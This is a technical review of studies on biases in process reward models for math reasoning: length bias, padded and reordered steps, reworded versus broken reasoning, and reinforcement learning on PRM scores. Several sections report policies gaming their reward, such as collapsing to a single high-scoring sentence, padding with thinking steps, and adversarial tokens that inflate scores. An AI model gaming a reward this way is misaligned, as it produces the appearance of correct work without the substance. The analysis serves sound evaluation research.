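These accuracies count only right answers, so ProcessBench is the paper's only test of how well CoLD judges steps. The jointly trained PRM has an average F1 score of 60.9 there, compared with 56.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which has the same kind of base model and was also trained on PRM800K. CoLD's lead is small on GSM8K (68.6 against 68.2) and larger on the harder subsets, reaching seven points on Omni-MATH.

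This is encouraging, but the comparison is with a PRM that the Qwen team trained, not with the unchanged PRM from CoLD's own experiments, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. The researchers don't state in the appendix whether the test used r or the corrected score r\*, or how they set the cut-off between right and wrong steps. They write that CoLD beats nearly all open PRMs, but their table leaves out the much stronger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

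Zheng and colleagues also report that CoLD improves reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem (six here) and rewards each one relative to the others in its group. Answers could run to 16,384 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for padding. The results appear only as a plot, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The improvement may also come partly from the sign of the reward. Corrected scores are always negative at c = 1.1, so summing them would discourage padding, as with CRM's log rewards, even if the bias estimator had learned nothing about length. A fair control would subtract a constant from the unchanged PRM's scores to make them always negative too.

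The most direct test of the correction, CoLD, would need only the pairs of steps that the team already has. It would measure the score gap between each original step and its longer version before and after applying CoLD, and do the same for pairs of one valid step and one step with an error. A good correction should shrink the first gap and leave the second unchanged. An earlier version of the paper plots the scores of original and lengthened steps after the correction and describes the two distributions as much closer, but it does not give a number for the remaining gap or include such a plot for invalid steps.

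## Extra steps, reordered steps and confident words

Besides lengthening each step, a language model can add steps, reorder them or state them more confidently. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues made each of these edits to thousands of solutions and measured how the scores of five PRMs changed. They also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a critic that reads a whole solution and answers 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

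### Three edits that leave the answer alone

Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, 400 from MATH500, 400 from GSM8K and 200 from PRMBench. In half of the solutions, the model then inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. After the researchers removed unreadable output and the edits that annotators rejected, 4,687 solutions remained. The table shows each type of edit applied to the paper's example and the share of edits of that type that annotators judged invalid.

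| Edit | The solution after the edit | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| None | First, a = 2 · 3 = 6; independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4; then a + b = 10 | |
| Added steps | The same, with "a is now defined" after the first line and "both a and b are computed" after the second | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | The line for b comes before the line for a | 11.3% |
| Confident words | Clearly, a = 6; by definition, b = 4; it is immediate that a + b = 10 | 1.1% |

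To reorder the steps, a program tracks which step defines each variable, so that no step comes before one it depends on. The steps in the ticket solution could not be reordered, because 50 − 32 uses the 32 from an earlier step. When more than one order is possible, the program reverses the steps or moves the step the PRM scored highest towards the front or the back.

Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing checked 500 edited solutions without knowing which edit had been made or what the scores were. The unchecked solutions presumably contain invalid edits at similar rates, so roughly 500 invalid reorderings would remain in the data.

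A program marked solutions correct based only on their final answers, so this benchmark underrates a PRM that rejects a right answer reached through a wrong step.

### Two ways to measure the damage

The main measure is the loss of correlation between scores and correctness:

drop = ρ(S, Y) − ρ(S′, Y)

S and S′ are a solution's scores before and after the edit, and Y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The Pearson correlation ρ is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

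The inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, meaning S′ > 1.1 × S. A rise from 0.60 to 0.67 counts, and so does one from 0.05 to 0.06. A solution that starts above 0.91 cannot count, because the maximum score is 1. The rate therefore mostly describes solutions that the PRM already scored low. It also excludes falls in score, so a PRM whose scores only fluctuate randomly would have a high rate.

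An edit that raised every score by the same amount could produce a high inflation rate and leave the correlation unchanged. Shuffling the scores would lower the correlation but keep the average the same.

### Why restatements lift an average

Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone inserts m restatements that average r_ins. If the original steps keep their scores, the mean changes by

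m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r̄)

If a solution has four steps averaging 0.6, adding two restatements scored at 0.9 raises its mean by 2/6 × 0.3 = 0.1, to 0.7. It would then beat an unpadded solution at 0.65. If the restatements scored 0.5, the mean would fall to 0.57. Adding the same number of steps also changes the score more in a short solution, and Shihab and colleagues did find a stronger effect on GSM8K, whose solutions are shorter.

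This arithmetic explains inflation better than it explains a loss of correlation. If every solution had four steps and gained two restatements scored at 0.9, each solution's score would change from S to (4S + 1.8) / 6. The new score is a linear function of the old one, so its correlation with correctness would be the same. For the correlation to fall, the restatements' scores or their share of the solution must vary between solutions, or the restatements must change the scores of the original steps.

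Adding high-scoring restatements can't by itself raise the minimum step score. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, adding two restatements at 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.3. The product falls by 19%, and the last step's score stays the same if the restatements come earlier. Under any of these rules, padding helps only if the restatements make the PRM score the later steps higher. That is possible because the restatements become part of the prefix, but the study reports scores only for whole solutions.

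A language model can also learn to exploit average step correctness during reinforcement learning. In *ScalePRM* (2025), this average made up 40% of one reward, and the model learned to split simple operations into many sub-steps. That reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four tested.

### What the edits did to each model

Each cell gives the drop in correlation and then the inflation rate.

| Model | Correlation before | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
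|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 / 22.4% | 0.152 / 32.8% | 0.011 / 6.5% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 / 11.8% | 0.115 / 30.2% | 0.020 / 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 / 47.6% | 0.035 / 21.5% | 0.015 / 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 / 38.8% | 0.049 / 15.1% | 0.010 / 8.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 / 1.9% | −0.014 / 1.4% | 0.002 / 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 / – | 0.014 / – | 0.006 / – |

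Shihab and colleagues conclude that reordering hurts Math-Shepherd and Skywork most, while added steps hurt Qwen and DeepSeek most. This is clear for Skywork and Qwen. For Math-Shepherd, the 95% intervals for reordering (0.114 to 0.190) and added steps (0.105 to 0.151) overlap, so it is uncertain which hurts it more. Added steps also reduce correlation more for Math-Shepherd than for Qwen's PRM, although Qwen's inflation rate is twice as high.

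RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its correlation was low to begin with. In the Salesforce tests, a PRM from the same project raised best-of-8 accuracy by eight points, so the 0.100 correlation may partly reflect how the researchers read its scores here.

None of the edits affected the critic much, but it gives the whole solution a single score of 0 or 1, so added steps can't inflate an average. It also isn't clearly a better judge than Qwen's PRM, which had a correlation of 0.345 even after steps were added, slightly above the critic's 0.340 before any edit.

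As a control, the researchers inserted neutral filler into the solutions, which lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by 0.012. They call this drop insignificant, but their interval of ±0.005 excludes zero. It is still less than a tenth of the drop from restatements, so structured edits do more harm than filler. The researchers don't report an inflation rate for filler, which would show how many scores rise by 10% after any harmless change.

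### Qwen's PRM and the wrong aggregation rule

The 47.6% for Qwen's PRM is the highest inflation rate in the study, but it depends on Shihab and colleagues' decision to average the step scores for every PRM. Averaging matches Skywork's instructions, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed Qwen's PRM, multiply its step scores, and Math-Shepherd's developers take the minimum.

The flamingo solution on Qwen's model card has four step scores, which average 0.79, and the lowest is 0.19. Adding three restatements scored at 1.0 would raise the mean to 0.88, an 11% increase and enough to count as inflated, but the minimum and the product would both stay at 0.19.

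Averaging step scores also hides much of what Qwen's PRM detects. If the PRM scores the planted error in an eight-step solution 0.1 and the other seven steps 1.0, the mean is 0.89 and the product is 0.1. The correlation of 0.434 before any edit may therefore understate how well this PRM separates correct from wrong solutions.

Averaging step scores would inflate a solution's score even if the judge of steps were perfect. Suppose the judge gives 1 to valid steps and 0 to invalid ones, and a solution has one invalid step out of four. Restating two of the valid lines raises the mean from 0.75 to 0.83, again by 11%. The judge is right to give the added lines a 1, since a restatement of a true line is valid.

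Other benchmarks would count the restatement as an error. PRMBench labels redundant steps as wrong, and so does *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,995 solutions into which GPT-4o inserted 20 kinds of error. Li and colleagues found redundant steps harder to detect than most other kinds. Qwen's PRM had a PRMScore of 69.6 on redundant conclusions in a solution's summary, compared with 75.0 to 86.9 on other errors in the summary. By these benchmarks' standard, a PRM should give restatements low scores, so padding would lower the average. Math-Shepherd's mean score did fall slightly after padding, by 0.027. *EST-PRM* counts that PRM as vulnerable because its correlation also fell, while PRMBench would credit it for the low scores.

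### Order or position?

Of the three edits, reordering is most likely to break a solution. A perfect judge would lower the score of an invalid reordering even though the final answer is still right. If half of the solutions are correct and the judge scores 11.3% of the correct ones as 0 after reordering, its correlation with answer correctness falls from 1 to 0.89, or about 11%. Qwen's PRM lost 8% of its correlation and DeepSeek's lost 12%, so invalid reorderings alone could explain their drops. Math-Shepherd lost 40% and Skywork lost 28%, which is more than invalid reorderings alone could explain.

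Shihab and colleagues offer a theory for the loss. If reordering adds random noise to the scores that has nothing to do with correctness, the correlation shrinks by a factor of

σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_η²)

where σ_S is the spread of the original scores and σ_η is the spread of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would need a spread 1.3 times that of the scores themselves. Their own plot doesn't fit this theory, although they say it does. It shows the scores of the solutions with planted errors moving up while those of the correct solutions stay roughly where they were. Such a change is related to correctness, and it is worse than noise because it favours wrong solutions.

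The researchers infer that Math-Shepherd and Skywork mix the content of a step with its absolute position. But reordering can also disrupt the flow of the text, because the program tracks variables and definitions but not wording. A step that begins "Next" or "Finally" can land near the start, and a PRM could react to that without using step numbers. The filler control makes this more plausible if the filler came as separate lines, since it would then have pushed later steps further down the solution, and Math-Shepherd's correlation hardly changed. The researchers also planned a control with random reordering but report no result for it.

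### Other evidence on position

A step's position could serve as a cue because labels vary with it. *VisualPRM* (2025) describes VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of problems with images, in which the first three steps are rarely wrong and the error rate then climbs with the step number. The rate falls after step 15, but few steps come that late. The paper attributes the rise to harder problems needing more steps. A classifier trained on data with this pattern could lower its loss by scoring early steps higher than late ones.

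Such a classifier would miss early errors and catch late ones, as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval do on PRMBench. *MPBench* (2025), another benchmark with images, found that some models also judged later steps slightly better. It suggests that more context and training data biased towards later steps could be the causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

Li and colleagues compared where models place the first error with where it really is. The solutions they used have 8.7 steps on average, with the first error at step 4.7 on average. Qwen's PRM and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tended to report errors too late, while Math-Shepherd tended to report them too early.

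Differences in strictness would also produce this result, which looks like evidence of a position cue. On these solutions, Math-Shepherd accepts 73.3% of valid steps and Qwen's PRM accepts 90.8%. Suppose two models ignored position and accepted valid steps at random at these rates. If the first error were in step 5, the stricter model would raise a false alarm before reaching it 71% of the time, and the more lenient one 32%. Qwen's PRM also rejects only 42.9% of wrong steps, so it often accepts the first error and stops at a later one.

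The kind of error also affects where models locate it. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), language models asked to locate mistakes in students' solutions flagged misreadings of the question much later than they occurred, but showed no such delay for calculation errors. A misreading may look harmless until later steps build on it. A step classifier can't use those later steps, so it may miss an early error for lack of information. In one example from *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), a PRM that reads forwards gave a wrong coordinate in step 3 an inconclusive score of 0.46, while one that reads backwards from the end gave it 0.05. In another example, the forward PRM correctly gave a wrong step 0.01, while the backward PRM gave it 0.63.

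The clearest sign of a position effect comes from a language model judge. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini underrated calculation steps at every position, especially later in the solution. Its largest error was on restatements in the last fifth of a solution, where the share it passed was 43.9 percentage points below the share that were correct. Restatements like those in *EST-PRM* would therefore probably lower the average score this judge gives a solution. It is unknown whether step classifiers share this bias.

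### Confident words

Adding "clearly" or "trivially" to every step had very little effect. The correlation fell by between 0.002 and 0.020. For Math-Shepherd it fell by 0.011, no more than with neutral filler, and the average score fell by 0.003. *EST-PRM* nonetheless claims in its abstract that confident wording distorts reward calibration, which these numbers hardly support.

The highest inflation rate from confident words was 13.9%, for Qwen's PRM. Without a rate for filler to compare it with, it is hard to know how much of this is ordinary random variation among low scores. Tiwari and colleagues also found that scores from Qwen's and Skywork's PRMs barely change when a step's style changes but its meaning doesn't. On PRMBench, Qwen's PRMs detect confident false claims more often than any other type of error, so a confident tone doesn't seem to help errors pass there.

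Some of the phrases have a mathematical meaning. "Without loss of generality" claims that one case covers all the others, and "by definition" is wrong for 5 − 1 = 4. A strict judge could object to both, so a slightly lower score isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Three simple defences

Shihab and colleagues tested three ways of detecting edited solutions on Math-Shepherd, using 1,000 unedited solutions to set the thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random edited solution as more suspicious than a random unedited one, so guessing gives 0.5.

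| Defence | Added steps detected | Reordered steps detected | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the PRM's and the critic's score | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Penalty of 0.02 per step | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |
| Comparison with the range of normal scores | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

The best defence misses most edited solutions, and it would be hard to use. The published rule raises an alarm when the lower of the two scores for the edited solution is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original, but a developer who receives an edited solution doesn't have the original. The rule also can't produce the reported false alarms, because the lower of the two scores for an unedited solution can't exceed the PRM's own score for it. The code probably differs from the formula.

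The step penalty also needs an original solution. The researchers write that it can't deal with reordering, which leaves the number of steps unchanged, but in their results it detected more reordered solutions than padded ones.

The range check failed completely. Shihab and colleagues attribute this to edited solutions keeping their scores within the normal range, but the published formula flags unusually low scores, so an edit meant to raise a score would not trigger it. None of the three defences replaces the average with the minimum or the product. Either change would remove the direct gain from added steps without having to detect them.

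## Reworded reasoning compared with broken reasoning

The edits in *EST-PRM* all leave a solution's final answer unchanged, and a PRM that gave every solution the same score would show no change in score under any of them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues pair harmless edits with edits that break the reasoning, so a good PRM has to keep its score after a harmless edit and lower it when the reasoning breaks. They built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o edit problems and solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and it contains thousands of pairs of an original and its edited version.

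### Four harmless edits and four harmful ones

Four of the edits change only how a solution is written. The first rephrases steps, turning "Compute the sum of the first three terms" into "Add the initial three numbers together" without changing the calculation. The second makes steps wordier, and the third shortens them, for example by cutting "can be expressed as" from a line about the height of a beanstalk. The fourth reorders the text within a step, for example by putting the number of apples Josh now has before the reason for it.

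In the published example of a wordier step, the original and the wordier version both divide each side of 8x = 12 by 4 and conclude that x = 3, although x is 1.5. The mistake should appear in both versions because a label-preserving edit has to keep a wrong step wrong.

The other four edits are meant to make a solution invalid:

- **Swapped question:** a solution about Jeff's walk to work appears under a question about the length of a red rope.
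- **Changed numbers:** Jeff now lives 8 miles from work and goes 7 times a week, but the solution still uses 3 miles and 5 trips.
- **False assumption:** a step in a remainder problem gains a sentence assuming that a and b are both greater than 20.
- **Removed question:** the PRM receives only the solution.

Removing the question differs from the other three because the PRM then has no problem to check the reasoning against, so keeping the same score isn't necessarily a mistake.

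GPT-4o also did the first round of checking. It checked whether the harmless edits kept the same operations, results and line of argument, and whether the harmful ones contained the intended fault. The researchers then inspected the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5 and dropped those with faulty edits.

This procedure misses the pairs that matter most for the paper's argument. When a PRM fails to detect broken reasoning, its score hardly changes, so no human reviews the pair. Some of the inserted assumptions may be harmless, in which case the score should hardly change.

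### How the scores changed

The researchers tested the 7B Skywork PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and subtracted each solution's original score from its score after the edit. For Skywork, they used the last step's score because they interpreted it as the probability that the solution will succeed. For Qwen, they used the lowest step score because it learned to locate the first error. The table gives the mean change, with standard deviation in brackets.

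| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork PRM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Less verbose | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question swapped | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
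| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Part of the gap between the two columns may come from the aggregation rules. Under the minimum rule, a low score on one line that contradicts the question gives the whole solution a low score. Under the last-step rule, an early error lowers the solution's score only if it lowers the PRM's score for the final step. Scoring both PRMs with both rules would show how much of the gap remains when the rule is the same.

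The table leaves out the starting scores. No score can go below zero, so the average drop can't exceed the average starting score. Qwen's drop of 0.85 after the numbers changed means that those solutions started at 0.85 or higher on average. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, found errors in 2,221 of its 3,400 solutions. A perfect judge would score those 0 and the rest 1, for an average of 0.35. Unless the table is wrong, the edited solutions were mostly ones that Qwen's PRM already scored highly, presumably because most of them were correct.

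### Do the PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". They argue that because scores barely move when the wording changes and often stay high when the logic breaks, the PRMs must be responding to text that reads like good reasoning. In the abstract of a 2025 version, they claimed only that PRMs can overlook logical errors in solutions that stay fluent. The later paper adds other evidence, including a training experiment and the finding that directly optimising the input raised some models' scores on flawed solutions.

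The static results don't support the stronger claim for Qwen's PRM. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution, and therefore its fluency, unchanged. A PRM that judged only fluency would give the solution the same score, but the score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.85 on average, so it must be comparing the solution with the question. Most solutions lost a lot, because no score can fall by more than 1, which means at most one solution in six can have lost less than 0.1.

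The comparison could still be shallow, since a model that only checked whether the solution's numbers appear in the question would often show the same drop. Qwen's score fell much less when the question was unrelated, which suggests that the PRM reacts more to a direct contradiction than to a solution that doesn't address the problem. In the Salesforce tests, a smaller Skywork PRM also reacted more to changed numbers than to a swapped question. That study describes reward models as consistency checkers, which fits Qwen's results better than "fluency detector" does.

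The drop of 0.78 after a false assumption is harder to interpret. ProcessBench counts an unwarranted assumption as an error, so a PRM should reject the edited step. But the new sentence also has little to do with the text around it, and a PRM could lower its score for being out of place without recognizing that it is unjustified. A useful control would insert an equally abrupt assumption that the problem does justify. The large drop also doesn't mean that the PRM catches most errors, since the same PRM rejected only about 31% of the wrong steps on PRMBench.

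The researchers have a better case for Skywork. If one solution in five lost 0.75 after the false assumption and the other four didn't change, the mean and standard deviation would be exactly the published −0.15 and 0.30. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but the figures are consistent with a PRM that misses the assumption most of the time.

Missing the added assumption doesn't necessarily mean that Skywork's PRM judges fluency, though. In the published example, the edit only adds a sentence, and nothing suggests that later steps use the assumption, so the final answer stays the same. By the distinction drawn for the ticket problem, a PRM that judges steps should lower its score, but one that predicts whether the solution will end in the right answer has little reason to. The result therefore shows that Skywork's score is a poor measure of step validity, as we would expect if it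 predicts whether the final answer is right.

Changing the numbers in a solution is a fairer test of Skywork's PRM because it usually makes the answer wrong too, so both judges should score the solution near zero. Skywork's score fell by 0.45, which would be nearly the full drop expected if the solutions started at 0.5, but only half of it if they started at 0.9.

None of the benchmark's eight edits is designed to make a solution less fluent, so the results can't show directly that fluency raises the scores either model gives. A direct test would compare a correct solution in clumsy, ungrammatical prose with a flawed solution to the same problem in polished prose. A fluency detector would score the flawed one higher.

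### Text and table disagree on swapped questions

In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a swapped question, with a peak in the plot at a change of about −0.8, while Qwen's PRM largely fails to detect the swap. But in the table, the mean drop is larger for Qwen (−0.32) than for Skywork (−0.20).

The Qwen mean and plot are compatible. If a bit more than half of the solutions kept their scores and the rest lost 0.7, the mean change would be about −0.32, and the plot would still have a large peak near zero.

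The Skywork figures in the table are inconsistent with reliable detection. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. With a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most a fifth of the solutions can have lost 0.7 or more. The table may contain a copying error, since Skywork's entries for swapping the question and for removing it are identical, including the standard deviation. However, the Salesforce results weakly support the table, because a peak at −0.8 would mean that the 7B Skywork PRM reacts more to a swapped question than to changed numbers, the reverse of what the 1.5B version did.

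There is a similar conflict over false assumptions. According to an appendix caption, Qwen's PRM misses them, but the mean change is −0.78, so fewer than a quarter of the solutions can have lost less than 0.1. The main text is closer to the table here, describing a sharp peak at −1 and a smaller group near zero.

These conflicts matter because the paper suggests combining such models on the grounds that the two PRMs have complementary weaknesses. If the table is right, Qwen's PRM reacts more strongly to swapped questions, changed numbers and false assumptions, and Skywork's reacts more strongly only when the question is missing. Combining them would then add little on these tests. Until the researchers correct the plots or the table, it is unclear which PRM is better at detecting that a solution belongs to another problem.

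### Does longer wording raise scores or not?

The small effects of wording conflict with Zheng and colleagues' report in CoLD that lengthened steps consistently get higher scores. In PRM-BiasBench, more verbose solutions scored slightly lower, by 0.01 for Qwen and 0.03 for Skywork.

If length raised scores, making a solution longer and making it shorter should have opposite effects, but both lowered the scores a little. Assuming that any rewriting lowers a PRM's scores by the same small amount and that the two edits change the length about equally, the effect of length is half the difference between their effects, which is zero for Qwen and +0.005 for Skywork. The rest is presumably a reaction to GPT-4o's rewriting or to slight flaws in the edits.

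The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the studies tested different PRMs. The unnamed PRM behind CoLD's plot may be the team's own baseline or Math-Shepherd-PRM, and either could have a length bias that Qwen's and Skywork's PRMs lack. CoLD's selection results do show large differences between PRMs. For each MATH500 problem, four uncorrected PRMs chose from the same sixteen candidates written by MetaMath-Mistral-7B, half of them lengthened copies. Their choices had these average lengths:

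| PRM | Tokens in the chosen solution |
|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 324 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM | 381 |
| CoLD's baseline PRM | 555 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 649 |

Qwen's PRM chose the longest solutions, although wordiness hardly affects its scores in PRM-BiasBench, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. Its preference for long solutions also isn't consistent. With Muggle-Math-13B's solutions, it chose solutions averaging 399 tokens, slightly fewer than the 411 for CoLD's baseline.

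Another difference is that CoLD plots step scores, while PRM-BiasBench reports whole-solution scores. Whole-solution scores can hide a length effect only if it is uneven across steps. If longer wording raised every step's score by 0.05, the minimum and the last step's score would both rise by 0.05. If it raised only the middle steps' scores, the last step's score might not change, and neither would the minimum if the weakest step were elsewhere.

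Scores close to 0 or 1 are a third possible reason. The softmax that turns the difference l₁ − l₀ into a step score flattens out at both ends. Suppose longer wording always adds 0.5 to that difference:

| Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

The same bias shifts an uncertain step's score a lot and a confident step's score very little. Qwen's solutions probably started with scores near 1, at least if the harmless edits were made to the same solutions as the changed numbers. Scores near 1 also have more room to fall than to rise, so small random shifts would lower the average, which fell with both longer and shorter wording.

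This explanation fits Qwen's PRM better than the others do. It also fits that PRM's choice of long solutions in CoLD's test, where a tiny bias can decide between solutions with nearly equal scores. It works less well for Skywork. The table implies only that Skywork's solutions started at an average of 0.45 or higher after the numbers were changed, so a length bias may have had plenty of room to show up, but it didn't.

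Shihab and colleagues found a 47.6% inflation rate for Qwen's PRM, but they got it by adding whole steps and averaging the step scores, so it doesn't settle how the model treats reworded reasoning compared with broken reasoning.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same pairs of steps to the PRM behind CoLD's plot and the two PRMs in *Reward Under Attack*, and recording l₁ − l₀ and the final probability for every step. CoLD's pairs would be suitable, especially those that repeat a step's text word for word. If l₁ − l₀ rises with length for Qwen's PRM while the probability barely moves, its near-zero result comes from scores close to 1. If the probability also rises, but not for the lowest-scoring or last step, the aggregation rule hid the effect. If neither rises for Qwen's and Skywork's PRMs but both rise for CoLD's, only some models have the bias, and Qwen's and Skywork's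 would not need a correction like CoLD's.

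## Reinforcement learning on step scores alone

The solutions in PRM-BiasBench are fixed, and the models that wrote them never saw a PRM's scores. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after every round so that its next solutions score higher, and the policy can write more and more of whatever raises the score. Best-of-N selection can only pick among solutions that the policy already writes, which limits how far a small cue can mislead the selection.

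GRPO, which compares several solutions to the same problem, can make a small cue count for a lot. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give its formula for the advantage of solution i, the number that determines how strongly training makes that solution more or less likely:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

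If a PRM scores seven flawed solutions 0.90 and an eighth, equally flawed, 0.92 because of its wording, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the other seven scored 0 and it scored 1. A difference of 0.02, which is tiny in a fixed test, can therefore affect training as strongly as the gap between a right and a wrong answer. The cue would have little effect if the group also contained valid solutions with much higher scores, but when all the solutions are equally bad, it alone determines which one is favored. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

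### High scores and no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems. The only reward was the PRM's score, and they checked final answers just to track accuracy. They did one run with the 1.5B Skywork PRM and one with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

With Skywork's PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

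A perfect judge of steps would also accept this sentence, since nothing in it is wrong, so the collapse is weak evidence that Qwen's PRM relies on a shortcut cue. The main problem is the reward. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, adding a step can never raise it, so no full solution can score higher than one harmless line. Multiplying the step scores has the same problem. A PRM that predicts whether the final answer will be correct should give the sentence a low score, because it brings the solution no closer to an answer. Skywork's PRM is closer to that type, which may be why the policy trained with it kept writing full solutions.

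Adding up the step scores causes the opposite problem. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a policy trained on summed scores learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper proposes PURE, which uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so extra steps can't raise the reward. Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen run suggests that using the minimum can still reward stopping at once. This isn't inevitable, since the policy trained with PURE solved some AIME 2024 problems, also without checks on final answers during training.

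### Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy solve AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on. They then rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean PRM score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
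| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and call the remaining 57% the content component.

Calling the remaining 57% of the gain "content" is generous, because rephrasing doesn't change the number of steps, the formulas or the stated answer. A policy that had learned to write longer derivations or to finish with a definite answer would keep that part of its gain. The researchers describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed, which fits this explanation. Some of the 57% could also be real progress, such as a correct first equation in a solution that later fails. AIME accuracy can't show this because it counts only final answers. The steps would have to be checked by hand, and the paper reports no such check.

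More right answers can't explain much of the rise in Skywork's score, given the accuracy on the training problems. If the score were a probability of success, the rephrased solutions would be correct on about 14 of 30 problems, and the untrained policy's solutions on about seven. The PRM therefore already scored this policy far too highly before training began.

The 43% share attributed to style is also uncertain, because the researchers didn't rephrase the untrained policy's solutions as a control. In the static tests, rephrasing lowered the 7B Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If it did the same to the untrained policy's solutions, the share due to style would be 38%. Rephrasing may also have raised some scores by making clumsy solutions read better, which would hide part of the effect of style.

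### A weak policy and an easily fooled PRM

The policy could solve almost none of its training problems, which limits what the accuracy figures can show. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, 78% of groups of eight solutions would contain no right answer. If all the successes came from one easy problem, the other 29 would never produce one. Even a perfect predictor of final answers would have no correct solution to prefer in such groups. Rewarding only right answers would also have taught the policy little, so the PRM didn't necessarily cause the flat accuracy. The rise in the score is more informative, because the answers didn't improve to match.

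The experiments on Conditional Reward Modeling give better evidence that PRM rewards can lower accuracy, because the policies trained with a plain PRM had some accuracy to begin with, and it fell during training.

The choice of PRM probably mattered as well. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed AIME 2024 solutions. For the 1.5B Skywork PRM, appending the tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens raised the scores of eight AIME 2025 solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore".

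The search raised the 7B Skywork PRM's score much less, from 0.287 to 0.346, and the score for Qwen's PRM fell from 0.658 to 0.437. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a policy trained with the 7B Skywork PRM might have gained less from style. The researchers used that PRM in the static tests but not in a training run, so the 43% applies only to the smaller Skywork PRM.

### Short, cautious answers

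Adding a reward for the final answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, studies mathematics problems with images. The team built a language model, URSA-8B, and a PRM, URSA-8B-RM, and tried two simple ways of using the PRM in GRPO. One added a solution's average step score to its final-answer reward, and the other gave each step its own score alongside the final-answer reward. Both produced lower accuracy on 500 held-out problems than GRPO with the final-answer reward alone, and solutions became shorter in both cases.

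The researchers trace the shortening to the PRM's training labels. In solutions with wrong answers, Monte Carlo labelling usually marks the steps after the first error as negative. The researchers also had a Gemini model insert misreadings of the image into correct solutions, and labelled every later step negative. The PRM therefore learned to score late steps cautiously, which led the policy to write shorter solutions.

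Suppose a four-step solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, which average 0.84. If the policy instead guesses an answer after the first two steps and keeps their scores, the average is 0.93. If a right answer adds 1 point to the average, guessing increases the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of being right by less than about nine percentage points.

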